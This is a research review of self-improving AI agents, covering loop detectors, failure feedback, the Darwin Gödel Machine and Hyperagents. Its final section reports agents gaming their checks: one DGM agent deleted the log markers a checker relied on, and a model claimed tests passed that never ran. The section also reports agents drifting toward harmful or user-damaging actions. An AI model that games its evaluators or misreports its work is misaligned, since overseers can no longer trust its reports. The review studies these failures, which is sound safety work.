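Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, describe an agent from the company Minitap that operates Android phones. They began with a single language model that did all the planning and acting, and it failed in 105 of 180 runs. In 20 of those failures, it kept repeating an action that did not work.

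The improved system divides the work among five language-model components and has two defences against such loops. One is an instruction to the component that chooses actions, telling it to review its history and change strategy after repeated failures. The other is a loop detector written in ordinary code, which responds to any of three patterns:

- the agent has taken the same action on the same screen at least three times in the last twelve steps;
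- three actions in a row have left the screen unchanged;
- the agent has seen no more than two different screens in the last eight steps.

The first alarm adds a warning, with the evidence, to the model's input. If a second alarm occurs before the agent reaches a new screen, the code marks the current subgoal as failed and the agent must make a new plan.

Favreau and colleagues then ran the system without the detector on 90 tasks, twice each. It succeeded in 80.0% of runs, compared with 79.4% with the detector. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is −5.0 to +6.1 points, so the detector could have helped or hurt a little. The detector raised an alarm in only 22 of the full system's 232 runs, so it had few chances to affect the results. The model may also have escaped some loops by following its instructions, but Favreau and colleagues did not test the system without those instructions.

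The system also has a goal verifier, in which the model checks every requirement against the phone's current state before the task ends. Without it, the success rate fell by 3.3 points, again too small a change to distinguish from chance.

The mechanisms seem more useful together. A single agent with nearly all of them had a success rate 11.7 points higher than one with none. That difference does not measure self-monitoring alone, because the loop detector was inactive in this comparison and the weaker agent also had no screenshots. Dividing the work among several components had a larger effect, since removing the division lowered the success rate by 26.1 points.

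Detecting an error did not always lead to a repair. After typing text, the agent reads the field back and compares it with what it meant to enter. In 387 such checks, it found 14 mismatches but later entered matching text in only two of those cases. Some of the other mismatches may have been harmless.

### Checking each action

*META-Robot* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests for failure after each action instead of waiting for the agent to get stuck. The robot's language model writes a program for the task, along with conditions that should hold after each step. After the robot picks up a thin towel, for example, the gripper should be touching the towel and the towel should be off the table.

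If a condition is false, the model rewrites the code around the failed action and tries again, up to a limit. If the retries fail, the robot records the problem and continues. When the whole task fails, the model examines the record of which conditions changed at each step. It then revises the program, or the way the robot senses and checks its work, and runs the task again.

When Feng and colleagues removed the conditions in six sets of simulated tasks, the success rate fell in all six, by between 8.6 and 19.8 percentage points. The largest fall, from 95.8% to 76.0%, was on tasks that tested spatial relations. One of the other comparisons is less reliable because the full system's result covers only eight of the available tasks.

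A condition is useful only if the robot can observe it. A camera may not show whether the gripper has touched a thin towel, so the robot also measures the forces on its joints. It folded a real towel in five of eight attempts with this feedback and never succeeded without it.

These conditions resemble the error messages HACKER received, because a false condition identifies both the failed action and what it should have achieved. Minitap's loop detector reports only that the agent is making no progress, so the model has to work out why. This may be one reason the robot's checks helped more, but the tasks are too different to tell.

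### What the failure signal contains

*MineEvolve* (2026) tests the value of a more informative signal directly, using an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. Making a diamond tool there requires a long chain of earlier steps, such as collecting wood, making simpler tools and finding ore. After each subgoal, the agent's code records whether it succeeded, what changed in the world and the inventory, the type of failure, and a score for progress:

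$$p = \lambda_x \frac{\operatorname{Var}(x)}{\epsilon_x + \operatorname{Var}(x)} + \lambda_v \frac{\lVert \Delta v \rVert_1}{\epsilon_v + \lVert \Delta v \rVert_1} + \lambda_g\, p^{\text{goal}}.$$

The first term measures how much the agent's position $x$ varied, the second how many items it gained or lost, and the third its progress on the specific task. The $\lambda$s weight the terms. Each fraction starts at 0 and approaches 1. For example, if $\epsilon_v$ is 1, one new item gives 1/2 and nine give 9/10. The code marks an unfinished subgoal as stalled if its score is below a threshold. An agent that wanders in the wrong direction still scores well on movement, so detecting that it has stalled depends on the other two terms.

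When the agent stalls or fails repeatedly, the system writes a remedy that states when the problem arises and what to do about it. For example, if the agent cannot make a tool because it has no crafting table, the remedy is to get the table first. The agent keeps the completed part of the plan and rewrites the rest.

The experiment compared remedies based on three kinds of feedback. The agents had the same planner, the same number of calls to the language model and the same limit on stored knowledge. The figures are percentages of hard tasks completed:

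| Source of the remedies | Iron | Redstone | Diamond | Armour | All hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success or failure only | 42.4 | 24.7 | 10.3 | 18.4 | 27.1 |
| The model's written reflection on the attempt | 46.9 | 26.8 | 11.9 | 20.4 | 30.0 |
| The detailed record | 55.8 | 31.2 | 17.1 | 27.6 | 37.1 |

Adding written reflection, the method Reflexion popularized, to bare success-or-failure feedback raised scores by about 3 points, and adding the detailed record raised them by another 7. In a separate test, an agent that stored only remedies for failures did better in all four groups than one that stored only successful procedures.

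A record of a failed attempt may not show why it failed. *Reflect After Failure* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that moves around simulated rooms to answer questions such as which of two objects is nearer. A wrong answer could mean that the agent misidentified an object, did not look from enough positions, or followed a bad plan. The paper's system, HiMeco, scores each of these explanations after an attempt and uses the scores to write advice for later attempts.

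Replacing HiMeco's diagnosis with general reflection reduced accuracy on all four tasks tested, by 3.7 to 20.0 points. The samples were small, and the four drops together amount to nine questions out of 92. The diagnosis relies partly on simulator data that the agent cannot see. A robot in a real house would have no such record of what was in the room, so its diagnoses would probably be less accurate.

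### Repairs that outlast the task

The Minitap agent can abandon a failing plan and make a better one, but it starts the next task with no memory of the failure. Over 27 rounds of development, Favreau and colleagues diagnosed the failures and changed the planner themselves, much as Sacerdoti had done when he designed NOAH. The earlier version succeeded in 83.2% of its runs and the final one in 98.0%, on new instances of the same 116 tasks.

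The Minecraft agent stores its remedies. A filter rejects any that are too vague (such as "try again"), that the agent could not carry out, or that conflict with trusted knowledge, but a remedy does not need to have worked before it is stored. The stored knowledge was frozen at several points during 400 episodes, and the agent was tested with it on held-out hard tasks. Success rose as the agent gained experience, and it rose more than for an agent that stored written reflections. This is good evidence that the remedies generalise within Minecraft.

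The evidence that HiMeco's repairs last is weaker. With GPT-5.6 as its language model, HiMeco raised average accuracy from 56.9% to 69.2%, but Li and colleagues measured this on the same questions it had learned from. They also give three selected examples in which a lesson from one question helped with a new one, which show that such transfer can happen but not how often.

META-Robot stores each repair that passes a full run of the task, along with the conditions for checking it. Feng and colleagues tested these libraries on longer tasks without allowing any further repairs, and varied how much of the library the robot could use:

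| Share of the library available | Success on altered tasks | Success with objects swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 50% | 31.8% | 21.2% |
| 75% | 40.2% | 8.0% |
| 100% | 37.0% | 8.2% |

The stored repairs clearly helped on some new tasks, but a larger library was not always better. Irrelevant entries may have distracted the model, much as chunks that took a lot of computation to match slowed Soar down. Feng and colleagues warn against overinterpreting the pattern, because they tested only one random selection at each size, and the half-size library may have happened to contain the right entries for the tasks with swapped objects.

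An agent can also store repairs in the model's parameters, which avoids searching a library. *Governance Records as Supervision* trains a model on plans that VAL has approved and tests it on new cases. The validator then affects later plans as well as the ones it checked. But a faulty lesson is harder to remove from parameters than from a library, where a programmer can find the entry and delete it.

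## Agents that rewrite their own code (2024–2026)

An agent that stores remedies still runs on a scaffold that somebody else wrote. If its editing tool can only replace whole files, the agent can store a note to be careful with long files, but a tool that changes single lines would help more. Since 2024, several research groups have built agents that can write such a tool and add it to their own scaffolds. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, distinguish these scaffold changes from changes to the language model's parameters, and describe scaffold changes as typically faster and easier to reverse.

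Most of this work uses coding agents. A scaffold is a program, so an agent that gets better at fixing other people's software may also get better at fixing its own. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), from 2025, can edit all of its own Python code. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), SICA's reported score rose from 17% to 53% on a random sample from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Each task is an issue from an open-source Python project, and hidden tests check whether the agent's code change resolves it.

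### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with benchmark scores. Their system (DGM) keeps an archive of agents, and each agent after the first is an edited copy of an earlier one. The first agent runs on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has two tools, one that runs commands and one that views and overwrites whole files.

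DGM adds to the archive by repeating five steps:

1. **Choose a parent.** DGM samples an agent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
2. **Diagnose a failure.** DGM usually picks, at random, one task that the parent failed. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 reads the parent's code, the log of its attempt, its patch, and the hidden tests with their results. It then proposes one improvement, which must not be specific to that task.
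3. **Edit the code.** The parent receives the proposal, worded like an ordinary request for a software feature, and changes its own code. It does not see the failed task.
4. **Test the child.** The new agent attempts 10 tasks. If it does well enough, it attempts 50 more, and on SWE-bench the strongest agents go on to a total of 200.
5. **Archive the child.** DGM keeps any child that can still edit code, even one that scores lower than its parent.

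The rule for choosing parents gives agent $i$ the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha_i - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n_i},$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the share of tasks it solved and $n_i$ is the number of its children that work. Its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. With three agents in the archive, the chances might be:

| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
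|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 35% |
| B | 40% | 1 | 0.134 | 48% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 17% |

Agent A has the highest score but is not the most likely parent, because DGM has already tried four working edits of it. Agent C still has about a one-in-six chance of being chosen. In the SWE-bench run, two ancestors of the best final agent scored lower than their own parents, so a system that discarded such agents would have lost that lineage.

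Many of the edits improved basic tools. DGM's agents gained the ability to view part of a file and replace a single string, and later to make several attempts at a task and have a language model pick the best. One edit added a check on the agent's own patch. If the patch is empty or changes only test files, the agent resets the project and tries again, up to three attempts in all. This check resembles one of HACKER's critics, though it can only trigger another attempt.

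### Scores and comparisons

Zhang and colleagues ran DGM for 80 iterations on SWE-bench Verified and on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. They also tested versions with one part removed or changed:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any edits | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
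| First agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the largest difference. Without it, a harmful edit stays in every later agent unless another edit undoes it. Self-editing also seems to help, since the SWE-bench score was 11 points lower when the first agent did all the editing. But Zhang and colleagues present only one run of the full system on SWE-bench, which took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. They did repeat the full system three times on Polyglot, with an average score of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

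OpenHands, an open-source agent designed by people, solved 51.0% of the same 200 SWE-bench tasks. DGM started from a very simple agent and roughly matched a good human design.

The scores in the table probably overstate the gain, because they come from tasks that also helped to select the agents. On the full Polyglot benchmark, most of which was not used in the search, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a large improvement but smaller than the one on the selection tasks.

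Zhang and colleagues also tested the finished agents with other models and on other benchmarks. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the agent from the SWE-bench run solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the first agent. The same agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score. The agent from the Polyglot run transferred less well. It raised two other models' Polyglot scores by only a little over one point each, and it scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. Some of DGM's edits therefore helped with other models and benchmarks, while others mostly suited one model.

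SWE-bench Verified has since lost credibility. OpenAI, which had released it in 2024 as a set of solvable tasks, reported in February 2026 that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Its audit of 138 problems that models often failed also found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. In September 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed". The comparisons between versions of DGM are more reliable than the absolute scores, because every version used the same model and faced the same faulty tests. But a faulty test could also mislead the diagnosis by leading o1 to look for the cause of a failure in a correct patch.

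Since o1 reads the hidden tests, it could pass answers to the agent through its proposals. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits and found no sign of this, and the gains on other benchmarks are also evidence against it. Other self-modifying agents have exploited their evaluators.

### Choosing parents by their descendants

DGM assumes that an agent with a higher benchmark score will also be better at improving itself. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025), Wang, Piękos and colleagues reported that this assumption is often wrong. Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and its three children solve 15 each, while agent B solves 24 and its three children solve 30 each. Because the agents have the same number of children, DGM's formula would favour A for its higher score, but B is the better choice for further editing because its children perform better.

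The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore evaluates an agent by its clade, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. Its first estimates are guesses because a new agent has no descendants. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the system keeps a range of plausible success rates for each clade, draws one value at random from each range, and edits the agent with the highest draw. A clade with few results has a wide range, so its agent is sometimes selected even if the early results are poor. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent with access to the true value of every clade could reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions about which rewrites to accept.

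*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 56.7% on a set of 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and that a 2026 successor, the Mendel Gödel Machine, scored 78.3%. The scores aren't a fair comparison of the search methods, because each system used a different language model.

Another successor, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, changes part of the evaluation as well. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes it as adding a reviewer agent that judges work on each Polyglot task before the full test, and improving the reviewer along with the coding agent. The benchmark stays the same.

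### Making the improver editable

In DGM, o1 diagnoses failures by following a fixed set of instructions that no agent can change. HACKER was limited in the same way, since practice never altered its debugger. DGM partly avoids this limitation because the benchmark tests the same parent agent that edits the code, so better coding can lead to better editing. If the task were writing poetry, a better poet would not necessarily be better at editing its own code.

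Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, removed this dependence on coding tasks. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself. At the start, the task agent only passes its input to a language model and returns the answer. The meta agent receives the locations of the code and earlier results, the number of iterations left, and an instruction to modify any part of the code. The system keeps DGM's archive.

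Zhang, Zhao and colleagues first tested hyperagents on coding. The score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 0.084 to 0.267, a gain similar to DGM's, although nobody had designed the meta agent for coding. The team then ran the system on two very different tasks at once. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes a reward function, the formula that scores a four-legged robot's behaviour while it learns. During the search, the agent had to write a function for training the robot to walk forward. In the final test, it had to write one for training the robot to get its torso as high as possible, which works best if the robot jumps.

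The table gives the median score on held-out tasks over five runs of 100 iterations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Meta agent cannot change | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
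| Original DGM | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| DGM customised by hand for each task | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

Learning the right answer format could account for most of the rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out that the first agent scored 0.0 because its answers were in the wrong format. An agent that guessed at random in the right format would score about 0.5. The same problem affects the comparisons. A median of 0.0 means that at least three of the five runs ended with an agent that got nothing right, which suggests that those agents never learned the format.

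Robot reward design gives better evidence that an editable meta agent helps. The score rose to 0.213 with a fixed meta agent and to 0.372 with an editable one, a statistically significant difference. The full system's reward functions also usually made the robot jump, while those from the hand-customised DGM often made it stand tall instead.

The full system's median was higher than the hand-customised DGM's on both tasks, but neither difference was significant, and with five runs the comparison had little statistical power. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that the system can do for itself roughly what researchers do by hand when they adapt DGM to a new task.

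### What the meta agents changed

Some of the most useful edits helped the meta agent keep track of its earlier edits. In one run it wrote a performance tracker, which records each generation's score and compares the average of the latest five with that of the previous five. It also wrote a persistent memory for its conclusions and plans.

One series of notes concerns paper review. Generation 55 was the most accurate, at 63%, but it rejected too many good papers. Generation 64 was better balanced but slightly less accurate, so the meta agent planned to combine the two. Two generations later, accuracy had fallen to 52% and the agent was accepting 94% of papers. The meta agent attributed the drop to an overcorrection in generation 65, then wrote clearer criteria for rejecting a paper and made rejection the default in borderline cases.

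The meta agent had built itself the kind of record that Miller wanted debuggers to keep, and used it to identify one of its own repairs as the cause of a failure.

### Moving the improver to a new task

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also ran an experiment much like Koch's transfer test. They took hyperagents that had developed on paper review and robot rewards and gave them a third task, grading solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The meta agent could edit the task agent for 50 iterations but could not change itself, so the result depended on what it had already learned about making improvements. To separate the two parts of the program, they also transferred each part alone:

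| Part taken from the earlier run | Improvement in grading score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) |
| Task agent only | 0.100 (0.0–0.560) |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 (0.550–0.660) |
| Both | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, which is good evidence that the system had changed how it makes improvements as well as how it does particular tasks. When the researchers transferred agents from the hand-customised DGM, the improvement was 0.0, so these agents had gained no comparable skill.

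The starting score was again 0.0 because of a formatting failure. The transferred meta agents had already dealt with that problem in paper review and may have learned there to check the output format early. The experiment did not measure how much of the improvement this explains.

In a longer test of 200 iterations, the meta agents could keep changing themselves. Hyperagents from the earlier runs reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, but the difference was not significant. Earlier experience clearly saved time, but there is little evidence that it raised the final score. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

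The language model, the tasks and the scoring method stayed fixed throughout these experiments. The main experiments also kept a parent-selection rule written by the researchers, though preliminary experiments let the system edit that rule too. In Koch's scheme, hyperagents can make structural changes but do not change the criterion for judging an improvement.

### Whether an edit repairs the failure behind it

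Both systems show an agent's failures to whatever proposes the next edit. HACKER's patches repaired the failures that prompted them, but a rising score is not enough to establish that these systems' edits do the same, because the archive could be keeping lucky edits that had nothing to do with the failures.

Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, tested the assumption with DGM's published logs. For each edit, he compares the failure that prompted it with the parent's other failures:

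$$d = Y(e) - \bar{Y}(\text{other failures}).$$

$Y(e)$ is 1 if the child solves the task $e$ that prompted the edit and 0 otherwise, and $\bar{Y}$ is the share of the parent's other failed tasks that the child solves. He calls the average of $d$ over many edits directedness. If directedness is positive, edits repair the failure that prompted them more often than they repair other failures.

The test works because DGM picks the failure at random. Suppose a parent failed 20 tasks and its child solves four of them. If the choice of failure did not influence the edit, the chosen task would be as likely as any other to be among those four, so its chance of repair would be 4/20, or 20%. Adding up these probabilities over all the edits gives the number of repairs expected by chance. The calculation requires no estimate of task difficulty or the child's ability.

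In 12 of the 145 logged edits that He could use, the child agent solved the task that had prompted the edit, compared with 16.4 expected by chance. The repair rate was 8.3% for the failures that prompted edits and 11.6% for the others, a difference of −3.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8.2 to +2.0). The test could have missed a small positive effect, but He estimates that it had an 89% chance of detecting an advantage of 8 points.

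The programming language of the failed task made no detectable difference either. In particular, He found no sign that an edit made after a failure in one language, such as Rust, helped with tasks in that language in general.

DGM's design makes this result less surprising. DGM prompts o1 for an improvement that is not specific to the failed task, and it never gives the task to the agent that edits the code. Early in the SWE-bench run, o1 diagnosed three different failures and each time proposed letting the editing tool change a range of lines.

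That proposal also shows how an edit can be useful without being directed. If an agent fails many tasks because it has to rewrite whole files, a better editing tool helps with all of them, including the one that prompted the edit. The edit is then no more likely to fix the chosen failure than the others, so $d$ is zero on average even though the diagnosis was right. He therefore cautions that the result does not show that the feedback was useless or that the diagnoses were wrong.

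### How selection can raise the score

The average edit in the SWE-bench run changed the score by only 1.1 points, which suggests that most edits were not broadly useful in this way. Out of 58 tasks, a typical edit repaired about 7 and broke about 6. The designers wrote the goals of some DGM edits in advance, such as avoiding empty patches. Across the three SWE-bench runs, those edits raised the score by 0.34 points on average, while edits based on o1's diagnosis of a failed task raised it by 0.33.

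Selection among such edits can raise an agent's score steeply. Suppose each edit is equally likely to add or subtract 6 percentage points. If the agent always builds on its latest edit, its score will wander around its starting value. With an archive of earlier versions, the system can seldom build on the bad edits, and five good edits along one branch raise the score from 20% to 50%.

He simulated DGM with edits whose average effect was zero. The simulation used DGM's selection rules and took the size of the changes, the measurement noise and the share of working children from the logs:

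| Version | Best score observed | Median best score in simulation | Middle 90% of simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50% | 51% | 37–65% |
| First agent does all the editing | 39% | 44% | 31–59% |
| No archive | 23% | 24% | 23–27% |

The simulation reproduces the rise even though its edits have no tendency to help. This does not prove that DGM worked this way, especially since He took the simulation's settings from the runs he was trying to explain. The close match for the version without an archive is the least informative, because under his estimates its edits had no real effect in either direction.

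An edit with an average effect of zero is still much better than the random code changes that made early versions of EURISKO fail. DGM needed a language model whose edits helped about half the time.

In the logs, he found no sign that higher-scoring agents made better edits, but agents that edited themselves produced more working children. On SWE-bench, 49% of self-editing attempts produced a working agent, and the share rose from 43% in the first half of the run to 55% in the second. When the first agent did all the editing, the share fell from 42% to 23%, perhaps because later agents resembled it less and less. Self-editing therefore gave selection more candidates to choose from. This kind of gain is limited, because a system that starts with 43% working children can at most slightly more than double that number.

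### When the editor sees the failure and its answer

He then ran experiments controlling what the editor saw. The agent, a small language model called Qwen3-4B, answered 180 reasoning questions by following written instructions. The same model acted as editor. It saw one randomly chosen question that the agent had failed, along with the agent's response and the correct answer. It then wrote a diagnosis and a new set of instructions, which had to be general and could not mention the question.

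The original instructions were short and contained no deliberate errors. A second version added three bad rules. The model followed two of them, rounding arithmetic results to the nearest ten and writing counts in words when the correct answers used digits.

| | Clean instructions | With bad rules added |
|---|---|---|
| Score before the edit | 79.4% | 53.3% |
| Repair rate, failure shown | 51.9% | 60.7% |
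| Repair rate, other failures | 27.4% | 24.4% |
| Failures repaired, on average | About 10 of 37 | About 21 of 84 |
| Correct answers broken, on average | About 44 of 143 | About 11 of 96 |
| Change in score | −19.0 points | +5.4 points |

With both sets of instructions, the editor repaired the failure it was shown about twice as often as the others, so feedback can direct an edit when the editor is shown the failure itself. On the clean instructions, however, each edit broke about four correct answers for every failure it fixed.

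Many of these losses came mainly from changes to one line in the clean instructions, not from worse reasoning. The line told the model to keep its reasoning short and end with "Answer:" and the result. Editors often rewrote everything, and without that line the model ran out of space or gave its answer in a form the scoring program did not accept. Edits lowered scores by an average of 4.9 points when they kept the line and 26.0 when they changed it. More lenient scoring and extra space recovered about half the overall loss.

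The added rules gave the editor something definite to fix, but it still had to identify the cause. It did this fairly well for rounding. In five of six cases it found that the model had rounded when it should not have, and the new instructions limited rounding to questions that asked for it. The rule about counts was harder to fix. When the model answered "five" and the correct answer was "5", the editor often misdiagnosed the error as a failure to write the number in words. None of the 12 edits prompted by this kind of failure worked, and two stated the bad rule more firmly. He suspected that his request to keep the answer format had protected the rule, but after he relaxed that request, only one of 11 new edits fixed the problem.

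In these cases the model had a correct failure signal and direct access to the faulty rule, but it still misidentified the cause of the failure. The mistake also made the instructions worse, which retrying the single question might not have revealed.

### Tests on held-out questions

In a second study, He wrote his analysis plan before collecting the data, added another small model, Phi-4-mini, and scored the edited agents on 240 held-out questions. This time the editor could not change the line about length and format. He also made the comparison stricter by showing the editor, for the same failed question, either that question or a different failure of the same type.

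The evidence for directed repair is clear in Qwen3-4B, which repaired a question 20.0 percentage points more often when it saw that question itself (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 31.8). The evidence is weak in Phi-4-mini, where the difference was 6.7 points and not significant.

Repairs that fixed the question shown did not always improve performance on new questions. With the clean instructions, Qwen3-4B's held-out score fell by 0.2 to 1.0 points. The earlier 19-point loss had mostly disappeared. This is consistent with damage to the format line having caused much of that loss, but the two studies also differed in other ways. With the bad rounding rule added, the held-out score rose by 2.2 to 4.4 points.

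When He let Qwen3-4B edit only the instructions on arithmetic, which contained the rounding rule, it repaired 65% of the held-out questions that the rule had spoiled, even though the failure it saw came from another subject. When it saw the same failure but could rewrite everything, it repaired 8%. Because He already knew where the fault was, the restriction handled blame assignment for the model.

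He also tested an agent that answered questions about a shop's records by writing short programs. He put bugs in the functions those programs used, such as one that made a function read only the first page of a customer's orders. A different failure of the same type was as helpful as the question itself, because both came from the same bug and repairing one usually repaired the other. He had warned of this situation in DGM, where an edit can be valuable without fixing the failure that prompted it any better than other failures.

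Finally, He had Qwen3-4B edit its instructions eight times in succession, keeping an edit only if the score on a separate set of questions did not fall. When the instructions contained the bad rounding rule, the held-out score rose by 13 to 15 points, whether the model rewrote everything or one part at a time. GEPA, an established method for improving prompts, did about as well. With the clean instructions, none of the three methods helped on average. In these tests, the editing method mattered less than whether the instructions contained a fault that the model could find and remove.

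These experiments come from a single author's preprint and use models with only about 4 billion parameters. The rules and bugs that produced most of the gains were artificial. DGM's logs come from one system that used o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, and a stronger model might make more directed edits. The test would be easy to repeat, since a system only has to choose the failure at random and record the result for each task.

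## How self-modification has gone wrong in recent agents (2025–2026)

In He's experiments, edits that made an agent worse also lowered its score, so the damage was easy to detect. Other harmful changes leave the score unchanged or raise it. An agent may satisfy its evaluator without solving the problem, or get better at its task while becoming more willing to carry out dangerous requests. If the agent saves the change, later versions can inherit the fault. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that because adaptation itself can make an agent less safe, researchers have to track the effects of a change over time as well as test individual responses.

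### Satisfying the evaluator without solving the problem

Zhang and colleagues also used DGM to try to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without running the tool. In one case it reported that six software tests had passed when it had run none of them.

The researchers scored each new agent from 0 to 2 on three SWE-bench tasks. An agent earned up to one point if a checking program found no invented tool use, and could then earn up to one more for using real tools throughout. The agent's code added markers to a log whenever a tool really ran, and the checking program relied on these markers. If they appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool.

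In a run of 150 iterations, one agent scored 1.67 by partly fixing the problem. Its ancestors had improved the log to make false claims easier to detect, then tried fixes such as deleting those claims from the output. Another agent reached a perfect 2.0 after only two edits. Despite an instruction to leave them alone, it had removed the markers that the checking program used to detect the fault, so the program found nothing even though the fault remained.

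A system that kept only its highest-scoring agent would have chosen the one that cheated. Like EURISKO's credit-claiming heuristic, this agent changed the records its score was based on without changing the criterion. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking program from the agents. They report that agents cheated more often when they could see the program, but they don't say how much more often.

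An agent can also learn from a poor measure of success while it works with users. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) simulated a customer-service agent that remembered its past conversations and the ratings it received, and tested it on ten queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. The researchers found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and come to associate refunds with good ratings.

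In a larger test, Shao and colleagues wrote the memories themselves. They prepared 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and feedback followed by a new query. In one medical case, the agent told somebody with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply, because reassurance had worked with earlier patients. The seven models chose actions against the interests of the user or the business in an average of 71.8% of cases with the memories, and in none without them. The researchers designed the histories to mislead, so the figure measures how readily models follow a bad pattern, not how often one arises in ordinary use.

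### Losing safe behaviour while learning harmless tasks

Shao and colleagues call such unintended changes "misevolution". They also looked for it in two systems that received accurate feedback and did not practise on harmful tasks. One solved SWE-bench tasks for three rounds and stored strategies from them. The other searched for a better workflow for short programming exercises.

The researchers then asked both agents to write harmful code. They repeated the test after instructing the first agent to treat its memories as references and the second to consider safety when it combined answers.

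| | Requests refused | Harmful requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Stored strategies: before | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| After | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| After, with the instruction | 66.9% | 13.1% |
| New workflow: before | 36.3% | 54.4% |
| After | 5.6% | 83.1% |
| After, with the instruction | 13.1% | 77.5% |

The new workflow produced three answers independently and selected the best, much like one of the improvements that DGM's agents made to themselves. Although this looked harmless, the selection step could favour the most detailed answer to a harmful request, and that answer was sometimes also the most dangerous.

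Training on self-generated data had a similar effect. Shao and colleagues tested language models that generated their own coding problems and learned by solving them. All the models became less safe, although the problems contained nothing openly harmful. Safety declined gradually in two models that the researchers followed for 200 training steps. Extra safety training raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

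In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) investigated why harmless experience has this effect. Their agents collected memories from ordinary tasks on websites and in simulated homes. Afterwards, all seven models carried out more harmful requests on all three safety benchmarks. On one web benchmark, the share of harmful requests carried out rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. When agents kept adding memories, no model returned to its original level of safety.

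To check whether longer input alone made the models less careful, Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38% of the harmful requests, compared with 51% when it had memories from continuous learning, so the content of the memories mattered. The memories described how to get things done but contained little about when to stop.

Part of the increase occurred because agents became more competent, not less cautious. In some cases the agent mainly learned the right output format from its memories, which let it complete a harmful task that formatting errors had previously blocked. This was the main cause in 18% to 39% of the cases that turned unsafe on the household benchmark, depending on the model. Storing examples of refusals reduced the harm but also made agents refuse harmless requests more often.

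*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared self-modifying personal assistants with otherwise identical ones that did not modify themselves. The assistants worked with a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. During ordinary tasks, the self-modifying assistants could revise their instructions, their handling of memory, or their tools. One wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default.

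In later tests, the self-modifying assistants behaved unsafely in 316 of 720 cases and the unchanged ones in none. This contrast exaggerates the effect, because Das and colleagues used a program to search for tests that only the self-modifying assistant would fail. Across all the candidate tests from that search, the self-modifying assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 (32%) and the unchanged ones 833 (24%). The difference is still clear, but neither rate predicts everyday behaviour, because the candidates came from a search for failures.

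The self-modifying assistants also completed 47.2% of the 720 tasks, compared with 35.7% for the unchanged ones. A user who noticed only completed tasks would have good reason to prefer the self-modifying assistants.

### Passing faults to later versions

An agent may write a tool for one task and then reuse it on another where it is unsafe. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks, such as unpacking an ordinary archive and then unpacking one that might overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases. In roughly half of these, the saved tool was insecure, and in the rest, the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. The reported rates have no baseline from agents without a saved tool, so they don't show whether reuse made the agents less safe.

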